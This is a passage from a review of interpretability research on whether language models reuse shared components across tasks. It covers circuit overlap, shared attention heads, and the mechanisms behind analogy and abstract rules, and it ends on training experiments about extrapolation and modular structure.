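Some of the component results depend on the model. The 5.4-point gap for relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are about 13 points. The other three models have gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. With averaged gradients, the Gemma circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these blocks, and an example circuit has 24 components. Two sets of 24 blocks must share at least 22, so their overlap can't be lower than 0.85 whatever the tasks are. This limit can't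 fully explain the near-zero gaps, because the Llama and Qwen models have them too, and their circuits include many attention heads.

### When the method matters more than the task

Both methods are meant to estimate how much the answer depends on each component's activity. Yet their component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits produced by averaged gradients for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The method therefore predicts the contents of a component circuit better than the task does.

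This is a serious problem for any claim to have found the module for a task. Suppose researchers identify 60 components as the addition module and show that addition fails without them. Another method might pick mostly different components, and the first method might pick many of the same ones for science questions. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because removing the circuit for science questions may also damage addition. To support the claim, the researchers would need to find largely the same components with a second method and show that the model can still do other tasks without them.

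The low agreement doesn't prove that both circuits are wrong. One method estimates the effect of patching from the altered prompt into the original run, the other estimates the reverse, and a network with backup components can respond differently to each. Relevance patching may also be worse at finding important components, since removing the component circuits it finds does little more damage than removing random ones.

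Which neurons are in a circuit depends more on the task than on the method used to find the circuit. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16, but the average overlap between different tasks was no higher than 0.12 in any model. The exception was the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark and shared many of their neurons.

### Seventeen shared components

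In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of all the blocks in the model. The other three are attention heads, and the researchers recorded where these heads attend from the last position in the prompt:

- The head in layer 4 places 76 percent of its attention on a marker at the start of the text, which is the same in every prompt. Such a head is called an *attention sink*, and at this position it takes in little information about the task.
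- The head in layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about nine in ten of the model's heads do.
- The head in layer 15 places 74 percent of its attention on the body of the prompt, often on the words the task depends on. These are the digits in addition, the values "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and the names in the name task.

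The head in layer 15 is the best candidate for a reused operation, since it seems to pick out relevant words whatever they are. But attention patterns show only where a head reads from, and the researchers did not test what this head does with the information. They also did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set.

### Components, neurons and features

Sparse-autoencoder features might combine the advantages of both scales, because they can separate functions that share neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B using averaged gradients. The specificity gaps in this table are percentages of the original accuracy.

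| Unit | Number in the model | Recurrence | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features recurred only somewhat more often than neurons, mainly because of addition, where recurrence rose from 4 percent for neurons to 41 percent for features. Feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Neither features nor neurons were nearly as consistent as components.

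The name task suggests one reason. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

Tasks may share a mechanism even when few features recur across them. An attention head that copies names may work the same way every time, while the features it copies change with the name. Counting recurring features would miss the copying operation and find only what the prompts have in common. Counting recurring components can identify the head, but not what it does for each task.

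### Does a shared head do the same job?

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts in the prompt the same and changed only the question. Each prompt states whether there is a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One question is whether the links from A to B and from B to C are both present, and another is whether the direct link from A to C is present. They slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later parts responded. In all five models they tested, the response depended on the question. In a small Falcon model, for example, one head's influence on another more than doubled when the question changed.

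They then changed the task inside Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the prompt. For each model, they subtracted the average activations when it was asked about fact 1 from the average when it was asked about fact 2. Adding this difference in an early layer made the models answer about fact 2 although the prompt still asked about fact 1, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. Both models switched answers on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, while random changes had no such effect. Adding the difference also made two later heads in each model respond mainly to fact 2. In Gemma, fact 2's share of one head's response rose by 97 percentage points.

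Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that the role of a shared component depends on the task. The facts a head responds to and its effects on later parts do depend on the task, but the head may still perform one general operation, such as fetching whichever fact the model needs. Similarly, a function that looks up phone numbers performs the same operation whatever name is entered. The two heads also had little effect on their own, since restoring either one's original output reversed less than 2 percent of the shift in the answer.

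Some attention heads appear to do a general job, with content that varies by task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, converted each head's output into scores for words. They called a head a *lexical task head* if its ten highest-scoring words included at least one that describes the task, such as "opposite" for finding antonyms. This had to happen in only a tenth of the prompts of a given style, which is a lenient criterion.

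In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average, 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or gave examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Similar tasks also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks such as translation often used different ones. One head in layer 16 writes "cities" when the answer is a capital and "companies" when the answer is the maker of a product.

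To test whether later parts use these words, Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activity on prompts about capitals and inserted it into prompts that contained only a country, such as "Japan:". The model then gave the capital more often, and the effect was similar whether the activity came from instructions or from examples. Inserting the same heads' activity from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect. Across 17 tasks, the method recovered 10 to 90 percent of performance, so these heads are only part of how the model represents a task. Earlier studies had found other heads that represent tasks, but those were mostly different for instructions and for examples.

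The residual stream contains a word for the task, such as "cities", which later heads use. This word is closer to a label than anything in a component circuit. But it describes the kind of answer the prompt requires, not the heads that find the answer, so it isn't evidence that the model represents one of its own modules as an object.

### Copying the wrong answer

Heads that copy from the prompt can also cause errors. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model is more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested whether the same heads cause this error for 19 different relations, such as countries and capitals, objects and colours, or parts and wholes. For each relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They also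 ran one search over all the relations together.

Of the 80 heads from the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the searches for a single relation. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the 80. The average overlap is better evidence, because a circuit for one relation shared about 33 heads with the combined set on average, compared with 6 expected by chance.

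Zheng and Shi measured how much of the harm from the distracting sentence disappears when they remove a set of heads. A score of 1 means removing the heads exactly cancels the harm, and a higher score means removing them more than cancels it.

| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| From the combined search | 1.46 |
| From a search on the same relation | 1.40 |
| From a search on related relations | 1.31 |
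| From related relations, without the combined set | 0.96 |
| Heads that single-relation searches rarely found | 0.08 |

On average, the heads from the combined search worked at least as well as those chosen for a particular relation. But heads found with one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and least well on unrelated ones. The heads therefore range from shared to more specialised, rather than forming one copying module or 19 separate ones.

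Removing the shared heads made the model better at the task, whereas removing parts that were important for everything would have made it worse. Removing random heads gave no improvement. The model also completed prompts that had no distracting sentence almost as well as before. The shared heads seem to contribute a specific operation, copying from earlier text, that the model applies to many relations even when it shouldn't.

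### Coarse measurement or real reuse?

Li and Subramani discuss two explanations for the overlap between component circuits. Components may be too coarse to separate mechanisms that happen to lie in the same place, or models may have general operations that serve many tasks. The evidence favours coarse components as the explanation for much of the overlap in MLP blocks, and general operations for at least some attention heads.

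Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block but use different neurons in it. The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that this is common. Counting such a block as reused would be like counting the neurons in the eight-neuron network as reused when the two tasks shared no connections. Some blocks may still do general work, such as converting tokens into a form that later layers can use, but showing this would require evidence about what they compute.

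A shared component may also do little more than pass on a signal. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can appear crucial when researchers replace its activity, even if it only collects or amplifies the results of earlier components. To look for the source of an ability, the researchers copy one component's weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, then measure how far this restores an internal state associated with following instructions. Their results suggest that some early components are sources, while attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the signals. If a routing head appears in the circuits of many tasks, the model reuses the routing, but the abilities may lie elsewhere.

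The evidence for reuse is stronger for attention heads, because researchers intervened on the heads as well as measuring overlap. Merullo and colleagues changed the inhibition heads in the colour task, and this affected the mover heads as they had expected from the name task. Zheng and Shi identified heads using one relation, then reduced copying errors in other relations by removing those heads. Both results concern finding and copying words in the prompt, so they don't show that models have equally general parts for skills such as arithmetic or social reasoning.

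Heads of this kind are compatible with the domain-selective neurons that Han and colleagues found, because different domains could use the same heads to bring information to a position and different neurons in the same blocks to process it. In both studies, specificity declines as researchers include more neurons. Li and Subramani's gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they took the top 30 percent of neurons in each example instead of the top 10 percent.

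Given the low recurrence of neurons, the neurons for formal reasoning may be a pool from which different problems use different subsets, rather than a fixed mechanism that runs every time. Han and colleagues ranked neurons for each task as a whole, so a neuron could rank highly without mattering in most individual examples. Removing the pool would still damage formal reasoning selectively. However, Li and Subramani studied much smaller models than Han and colleagues did, and larger models may use the same neurons more consistently.

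## Evidence from analogy and rule tasks: how models carry a structure to new items

The best evidence for reuse so far comes from attention heads that find and copy words in the prompt. Analogies and abstract rules require more than copying, because the model has to keep the same structure while all the items in it change.

An *analogy* maps one set of things to another while preserving the relations among them. For example, electrons correspond to planets and the nucleus to the sun because electrons orbit the nucleus roughly as planets orbit the sun. In this section, *abstraction* means following a rule about variables instead of particular things. The rule "the third item repeats the first" applies to any words, including words the model has never seen together.

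### Altered alphabets

Researchers first argued over whether language models can reason by analogy at all. *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with university students on several kinds of problem. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to change "i j k l" in the same way. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of letter problem, and Webb et al. concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training.

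Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on familiar material. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rearranged up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. On the simplest problems, people did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while three GPT models did much worse. Across all alphabets, people solved 75 percent of these problems and GPT-4 solved 45 percent. In number puzzles laid out as a grid, moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81 to 48 percent but did not lower people's. The contrast was weaker on harder letter problems, where people solved only 26 to 36 percent.

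Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet also requires the model to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. This explanation is plausible but perhaps incomplete, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet.

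People no longer outperform the best models on analogy problems in altered alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models problems in the scrambled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' reply. GPT-5.4 solved 99 percent of the problems involving neighbouring letters and 97 percent of those involving steps of two letters. People had solved 51.5 percent of the two-step problems, and of the five models only GLM-5.3 did worse, at 29.5 percent. Some models still have unexpected weaknesses. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63 percent of the two-step problems overall, but only 3 percent of those that required replacing a wrong letter in a sequence.

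These scores don't show how a model finds its answers. Newer models may also have trained on similar problems, because the scrambled alphabet had been public for more than two years. Examining what happens inside a model when it solves an analogy is more useful for studying modules.

### A school and a hospital

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on an invented world in which they controlled every fact. The world has two sets of entities with exactly the same relations. The entities and relations are meaningless tokens, but we can picture them as a school and a hospital. The model learns three kinds of fact:

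| Kind of fact | Example | Share held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | teacher – looks after – pupil | None |
| Composition | head teacher – manages – looks after – pupil | 10% |
| Analogy | teacher – counterpart – doctor | 10% |

In each case, the model has to predict the last token. If "pupil – counterpart – patient" is held out of training, the model has to infer the pair from the relations, since doctors look after patients as teachers look after pupils.

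The standard set-up used ten entities in each set, 10,000 possible relations, and a one-layer transformer with one attention head. The models learned the training facts first, then composition, then analogy. With more entities, analogy took longer to appear, both in absolute terms and relative to composition.

Analogy was also much more fragile:

| Change to the set-up | Analogy | Composition |
|---|---|---|
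| Only 100 possible relations | Not learned | Learned |
| 1,000 possible relations | Learned, then lost | Learned |
| 90% of analogy facts held out | Not learned | Little affected |
| Many relation facts missing | Not learned | Learned |
| Mild weight decay (0.01 or 0.1) | Learned sooner | Learned |
| Strong weight decay (1) | Not learned | Learned |
| Wider residual stream | Best at 128 or 256 numbers, worse at 64 and 512 | Improves with width |

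*Weight decay* is a penalty that shrinks the weights during training and often discourages memorising. Strong weight decay prevented analogy, which suggests that analogy depends on more than reduced memorising. Increasing model size did not guarantee analogy either. Deeper models did worse at first but recovered once the researchers adjusted the learning rate, so the effect of depth, at least, came from training settings rather than a limit on what such models can represent.

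The number of relations matters because relations are the only clue to which entities correspond. A set of ten entities has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 possible relations, nearly every pair has its own relation, which identifies it. With 100, many pairs share a relation, and the entities are harder to tell apart. Having so many relations makes the invented world easier than most real analogies, where a few relations such as "causes" or "is part of" are very common.

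The standard set-up has only ten analogy facts and tests the model on one of them, so the model could in principle find the answer by elimination. But elimination would not require relations, and the models failed when relations were too few or too often missing. Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers replaced relations in one set with random ones, and analogy still emerged in larger runs with 100 entities.

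### One vector for every pair

Minegishi and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in two steps. Training first arranges the entities' *embeddings*, the vectors that enter the residual stream, so that the two sets have matching shapes. The model then gets from any entity to its counterpart by adding one fixed vector, f:

target ≈ source + f

Here is how this could look with embeddings of two numbers instead of 128. For simplicity, the school stays where it is and the hospital moves.

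| School | Embedding | Hospital | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head teacher | (1, 3) | Medical director | (5, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Teacher | (1, 1) | Doctor | (4, 5) | (2, 3) |
| Pupil | (3, 1) | Patient | (0, 4) | (4, 3) |

After training, the steps from head teacher to medical director and from teacher to doctor are both (1, 2). If the model has learned f = (1, 2) from these two pairs, it can solve the held-out pair by adding f to the pupil's position, which gives (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3), the patient's position. Before training, the two steps were (4, −2) and (3, 4), and adding either to the pupil's position gives a point far from the patient's.

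The model can place the patient correctly without a training fact that pairs it with the pupil, because the patient's relations to the doctor and the medical director determine its position. The step from doctor to patient is (2, 0), the same as the step from teacher to pupil.

To track the first step of the process, the researchers used *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between counterparts:

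energy = sum over counterpart pairs of (distance between their embeddings)²

In the example, the energy falls from 20 + 25 + 18 = 63 before training to 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 after it. But low energy only means that counterparts are close together. If the doctor were at (3, 2), the energy would still be 15, but the step from teacher to doctor would be (2, 1), and no single vector would take all three sources to their targets. Energy also depends on scale, since halving every coordinate cuts it to a quarter without changing the arrangement. The researchers therefore also measured whether the step from source to target points in the same direction as f.

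The input is "pupil" followed by the token for "counterpart", whose embedding is f. At the second position, the residual stream starts out as f. The attention head attends to "pupil" and adds information about it to the stream, which then holds roughly pupil + f. The output layer picks the entity that best matches this sum.

During training, the energy fell and the head's attention to the source entity grew before the model could solve held-out analogies. The match between f and the steps improved along with accuracy. With 1,000 relations, the ability later faded and the energy rose again at the same time. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mostly correlational. Changing f directly and checking whether the answers change accordingly would be a stronger test.

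### Analogies in pretrained models

A pretrained model's weights are fixed, so it can't rearrange its embeddings for a new analogy, but it can change the vectors in the residual stream from layer to layer. Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B a puzzle with numbered entities. Entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. The task was to find which entity corresponds to 3, given that 1 corresponds to 6.

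The 2B model gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 74 percent. In the later layers, the vectors for corresponding entities moved closer together, and the probability of the correct answer rose at around the same point. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did Gemma 2 9B on ordinary verbal analogies from the E-KAR test.

The ability seems to depend on how the problem is presented. When the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked the entities, the 2B model ranked the wrong answer, 6, above the correct answer, 7, which it gave a probability of only 9 percent. The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker than in the small models, because many things change in a model's later layers as it produces an answer, and the researchers did not test whether Gemma adds a fixed vector.

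*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that finding a relation and applying it are partly separate steps. The researchers used analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell, and kept only those where the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer without the first pair. They then inserted activations from the analogy into another prompt that makes the model describe them in words. The activations for "Jane Austen" and "1984" often yielded the relation "author of" when the model had answered correctly, but much less often when it had answered wrongly, even though they still contained information about the author and the book.

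Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the wrong answers. Replacing the first pair with one from a correctly solved analogy changed the model's behaviour in up to 38.4 percent of cases. Of the remaining cases, patching activations to help the relation reach the second pair corrected up to 38.1 percent. Some failures therefore come from not finding the relation and others from not applying it. People mostly struggle to find the relation and then apply it fairly easily.

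### Why the order of training matters

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved when alignment arises in a simplified one-layer transformer. They studied a different kind of analogy, in which two things share one property and the model infers that they also share another. For example, the model learns three facts:

1. A chair is used for resting.
2. A sofa is used for resting.
3. A sofa is furniture.

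The test is whether it will also classify a chair as furniture, which it has never seen in training.

If the model learns facts 1 and 2 first, training turns the internal vectors for chair and sofa towards the same direction, because both have to produce the answer "resting". Learning fact 3 then links "furniture" to that direction, so it applies to the chair as well. Suppose both vectors are (1, 0), and the model learns fact 3 by giving "furniture" the output weights (5, 0). The score for "furniture" is then 5 for both the sofa and the chair.

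If the model learns facts 1 and 3 first, the two vectors have to produce different answers and stay nearly perpendicular, say (1, 0) for the chair and (0, 1) for the sofa. The output weights for "furniture" become (0, 5), which gives the sofa a score of 5 and the chair a score of 0. Learning fact 2 afterwards attaches "resting" to the sofa's direction but leaves the chair's "furniture" score at 0, so the model has learned all three facts and still can't draw the analogy.

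This result follows partly from how the proof sets up training. The second phase changes only the output weights, so the vectors for chair and sofa can't move closer together at that stage. The experiments don't have this restriction. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on artificial facts with all its weights free to change, and they also fine-tuned three pretrained models on facts in English. The last four columns show how often each model drew the analogy.

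| Training order | Similarity of the two vectors in GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Llama-3-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 0.995 | 100% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Shared property first | 0.80 | 100% | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared property completed last | 0.43 | 0.7% | 53% | 33% | 34% |

The order matters in every model. The pretrained models probably did better than GPT-2 in the last row because they had already partly learned that chairs are furniture.

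This theory does not fully explain the invented world of Minegishi and colleagues, where counterparts share relations but not answers, but both studies locate the analogy in the arrangement of vectors. The mechanism does not check whether an inference is sensible, so a model that has aligned whales with fish because they have similar shapes could predict that whales have gills.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" can't infer "A leads to C" unless training includes the seemingly uninformative fact "B is B". Adding such facts raised GPT-2's success rate on these inferences from zero to 99.7 percent. They help because the model has separate vectors for B as an answer and B as an input, and the extra fact aligns A with B's input vector. Minegishi and colleagues' models composed facts more easily, probably because they saw many examples of composed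 facts in training.

### A rule over variables

Abstract rules pose a different problem, because the items can be completely arbitrary. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two rules in Llama3-70B. (This is not the group that found the lexical task heads.) Under the rule ABA, the third item repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Each prompt has two complete examples made of random words and a third example without its last word:

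lamp river lamp
stone cloud stone
fork moon …

The model chose the right word ("fork" in this example) 95 percent of the time. Psychologists have used the same kind of task to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn rules over variables.

The researchers propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task in sequence. Their proposal relies on the separation within each head between computing which positions to attend to and computing what to copy from them.

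1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", such a head looks for a match within the example and finds the first "lamp". It then copies the position of that word and largely ignores the word itself. The residual stream at the second "lamp" now contains something like "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A. In "river lamp lamp", the head would find the match in second place and write B.
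2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the missing word. They look back to the last words of the two complete examples, find A in both places and predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, turn the variable back into a word. They look for the item that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy "fork".

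### Changing the variable but not the word

The main test used activation patching with two prompts. The first is the one above, and the second follows ABB and swaps the first two words in every example: "river lamp lamp", "cloud stone stone", "moon fork". The right answer to both is "fork", and the complete examples end in the same words. Only the roles differ, since "fork" is A in the first prompt and B in the second.

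Copying a head's activity from the second prompt into the first won't change the answer if the head carries the word "fork". If it carries the variable, the model will now look for B and answer "moon". To identify retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the words only in the unfinished example, so copying the activity of a head that carries the word itself should change the answer.

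They measured the effect by how far patching shifts the model's preference between the two words:

effect = (score of "moon" − score of "fork", after patching) − (the same difference before patching)

If "moon" scores 3 and "fork" scores 9 before patching, and "moon" scores 8 and "fork" scores 5 after it, the effect is (8 − 5) − (3 − 9) = 9.

The results matched the proposal. One group of heads carried the variable and had its effects in early layers, at the last words of the complete examples. A second group also carried the variable, but had its effects in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. A third group carried the word and had its effects in later layers. The three groups were almost completely separate, and each attended mainly to the positions the proposal predicts.

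The variables are not perfectly abstract. When the researchers compared the output of the first two kinds of head across prompts, it depended mostly on the role but also somewhat on the word. They suggest that this could help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some content than about other content.

Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. As the researchers removed more heads of any one kind, starting with those with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the heads with the *smallest* effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to do the same damage. This choice makes the contrast look sharper than a comparison with random heads would. The researchers also didn't test what other abilities the model loses, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads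 form a module for this kind of rule.

The middle heads may have a wider role. Earlier work found heads that produce *function vectors*, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads also tended to score highly as function-vector heads (correlation 0.82). Yang and colleagues calculated both scores on the ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation suggests that the two methods pick out the same heads for this task, but it doesn't show that the heads have the same function in other tasks. Ordinary induction heads, which match words instead of variables, were mostly different heads (correlation 0.13).

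### What makes variables emerge?

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes circuits of this kind as a form of symbol processing. Some cognitive scientists had argued that a network could process symbols only if its designers built in that ability. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated whether these circuits arise because of the transformer's design or its training data. They trained networks from scratch on the same two rules, with one complete example per prompt.

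To test whether a network had learned a variable, the researchers averaged its activations at the last word of the complete example, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average. If the network represents the rule the same way regardless of the words, it should now give the ABB answer. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts where it does.

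| What varied in training | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Rules (with 100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always play one role | All | near 0% | None | 98% |

The last row is the most informative. When every word always played the same role in training, the networks could answer new prompts almost perfectly by memorizing which words were A words and which were B words. This did not require a variable, and the flip rate was near zero. The networks trained on only 200 prompts failed on new prompts altogether, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The comparison between two rules and ten does not isolate the number of rules, because the sequences were also longer with ten.

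Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that former A words appeared as B words. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test if the roles had been fixed in training, but networks with larger vocabularies passed. Diverse data therefore affected the networks' answers as well as their activations.

These figures are from the point where each network first reached 95 percent accuracy. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long enough. A network can therefore solve a task without variables at first and develop them later, with little change in its ordinary test score. A much smaller transformer, with two layers instead of twelve, had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as it could solve the 50-word task. The researchers suggest that it lacked the capacity for the solution based on word statistics.

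The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, and the flip rate stayed at 90 to 100 percent. Even a plain multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Data and design had similar effects in a second task, where the network had to remember which attribute belonged to which name.

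The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but not the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads that Llama also has. They applied the rule by storing the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role, and rotating the activations so that the right word ended up where the output layer reads. A probe supports this account. In the first five layers, it could identify a word's role regardless of the rule, and from the eighth layer on it could identify the right answer instead. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more varied rules to develop.

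The perceptron has no attention heads, and the researchers don't know how it implements the variable. Very different parts can evidently perform the same function, so finding a variable in a network's activations is weak evidence of where a module for it might be.

### Comparing structures without comparing modules

These studies show reuse across the items of one task. The same vector f works for every pair of counterparts, and the heads in Llama apply a rule to words that are new in that role. But only a few of the experiments included a second task, and none removed the mechanism for one task to test whether performance on another task fell.

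These studies also show how little access to its own structure a model needs to complete an analogy. In the invented world, training aligned the two sets, so the finished model only has to add a vector. Gemma has to align entities while it processes the prompt, which is closer to making a comparison, but these are entities in the prompt rather than parts of the model. In Llama, the variables A and B represent the roles of words, and no part of the mechanism needs to represent the symbol abstraction heads.

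A model that can state the rule doesn't necessarily have more access than this. In Webb and colleagues' experiments with code, GPT-4 usually explained the rule accurately when it solved a letter problem. But anyone who sees the letters can work out the same explanation, so the explanation isn't evidence of privileged access.

A task requires access to modules only if the structures are in the weights and not in the prompt. For example, researchers could train a model to perform two operations on different sets of symbols, without ever describing either operation or mentioning both in the same text, and then ask it whether the operations have the same form. A correct answer would not by itself show access to modules, since the model might run both operations on a few inputs and compare the results, as an outside observer could.

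## Evidence from training experiments: does shared or modular structure help extrapolation?

Researchers who train a network themselves know exactly what it has seen, so they can test whether shared or separate parts help it with problems it hasn't. *Extrapolation* means solving problems that the training data does not cover, and there are at least three kinds:

- *Longer inputs.* A network that learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits has to add numbers of 24 digits. The digits are familiar, but the procedure has more steps.
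- *New combinations of known parts.* A network that has seen red squares and blue circles has to recognise a red circle. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.
- *Values outside the training range.* A network that learned how much electricity a city uses between 0 and 30 degrees has to predict its use at 40 degrees. The shared multiplier that Csordás and colleagues describe would help here.

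### A longer range from a related task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (six layers with six attention heads each) on groups of related tasks. In each group, the main task had only short examples, while one or two auxiliary tasks had longer ones.

In one group, the main task was to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The two auxiliary tasks used numbers of up to 32 digits, and each covered part of the procedure for addition. For 57 + 68 = 125, the outputs are:

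| Task | Longest numbers in training | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | 521 |
| Digit sums without carrying | 32 digits | 510 |
| Places that receive a carry | 32 digits | 011 |

Adding the last two outputs digit by digit gives 521, so the auxiliary tasks contain almost everything that addition requires.

Networks trained only on addition failed on numbers longer than 16 digits. Training them on two related tasks as well extended this limit to about 32 digits in the best runs, which matched the range of the related tasks. Accuracy stayed low beyond that, so the networks had not learned a procedure that works at any length.

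The same happened with subtraction as the auxiliary task and with several string and maze tasks. In the mazes, learning to find the shortest path extended the range of the task of tracing a search, including its dead ends, and vice versa.

Longer examples might help only because they train the network to handle later positions. To test this, Cai and colleagues combined addition with a task that has the same format but only requires copying the first number, and combined copying a string with reversing one. Neither control extended the range of the main task. Of the two auxiliary tasks for addition, digit sums helped more than carries, and using both helped more than using either alone. The procedures have to be related, but no theory yet predicts how closely.

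The effect is also unreliable. Cai and colleagues ran each experiment five times with the same data and different initial weights, and the results varied considerably. Even within one run, accuracy on numbers with 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training, while accuracy on shorter numbers stayed stable.

Pretraining on ordinary text may have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from between 160,000 and 2.56 million training steps, and fine-tuned each on short additions or small mazes. Later checkpoints generalised better to longer inputs. The model could hardly do these additions before fine-tuning, and the maze symbols were new to it. Cai and colleagues conclude that pretraining provides reusable structure. But later checkpoints are probably better at learning in general, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from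 theirs.

### Do shared heads cause the transfer?

Cai and colleagues looked for shared structure by comparing the tasks at successive points in training. They measured how much the attention patterns differed between two tasks. They also ablated each head and compared how much accuracy each task lost. They then checked whether these differences shrank along with the *generalisation gap*, the difference in accuracy between the main and auxiliary tasks across input lengths.

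In the arithmetic tasks, both differences tended to shrink as the gap shrank. In the string tasks, only the difference between the maps tended to shrink with the gap. When the auxiliary task was copying the first number, neither difference tracked the gap.

This is what one would expect if shared heads caused the transfer, but a correlation across checkpoints can't show that they did. Training might improve both tasks and separately make their heads more alike. The ablation measure may also depend on the gap itself, because ablating heads can't lower accuracy on a task the network already fails. Two ablation maps could therefore become more similar just because the two accuracies do. The control is less informative than it looks, because a pair of tasks without transfer shows little improvement that could correlate with head similarity.

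A better experiment would control whether addition and the carry tasks share heads. Researchers could make the tasks use the same heads in some networks and separate heads in others, with equally many heads available to each task. If sharing causes the transfer, both kinds of network should learn short additions, but only those with shared heads should extrapolate to 32 digits.

A test that needs less compute would use a network that has already been trained. Researchers could choose a 24-digit addition that the network gets wrong, record the activity of the shared heads during a carry task on the same numbers, and insert that activity while the network does the addition. If this corrected the answer, it would show that addition can use the output of these heads, but not that sharing during training caused addition to work on longer numbers.

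### Noise that separates channels

Sharing should help when two tasks require the same procedure, but keeping parts of a task separate may help more when they are independent. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) studied a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depends on only one input. After ordinary training, the network mixed the inputs in its early layers and separated them again in later ones.

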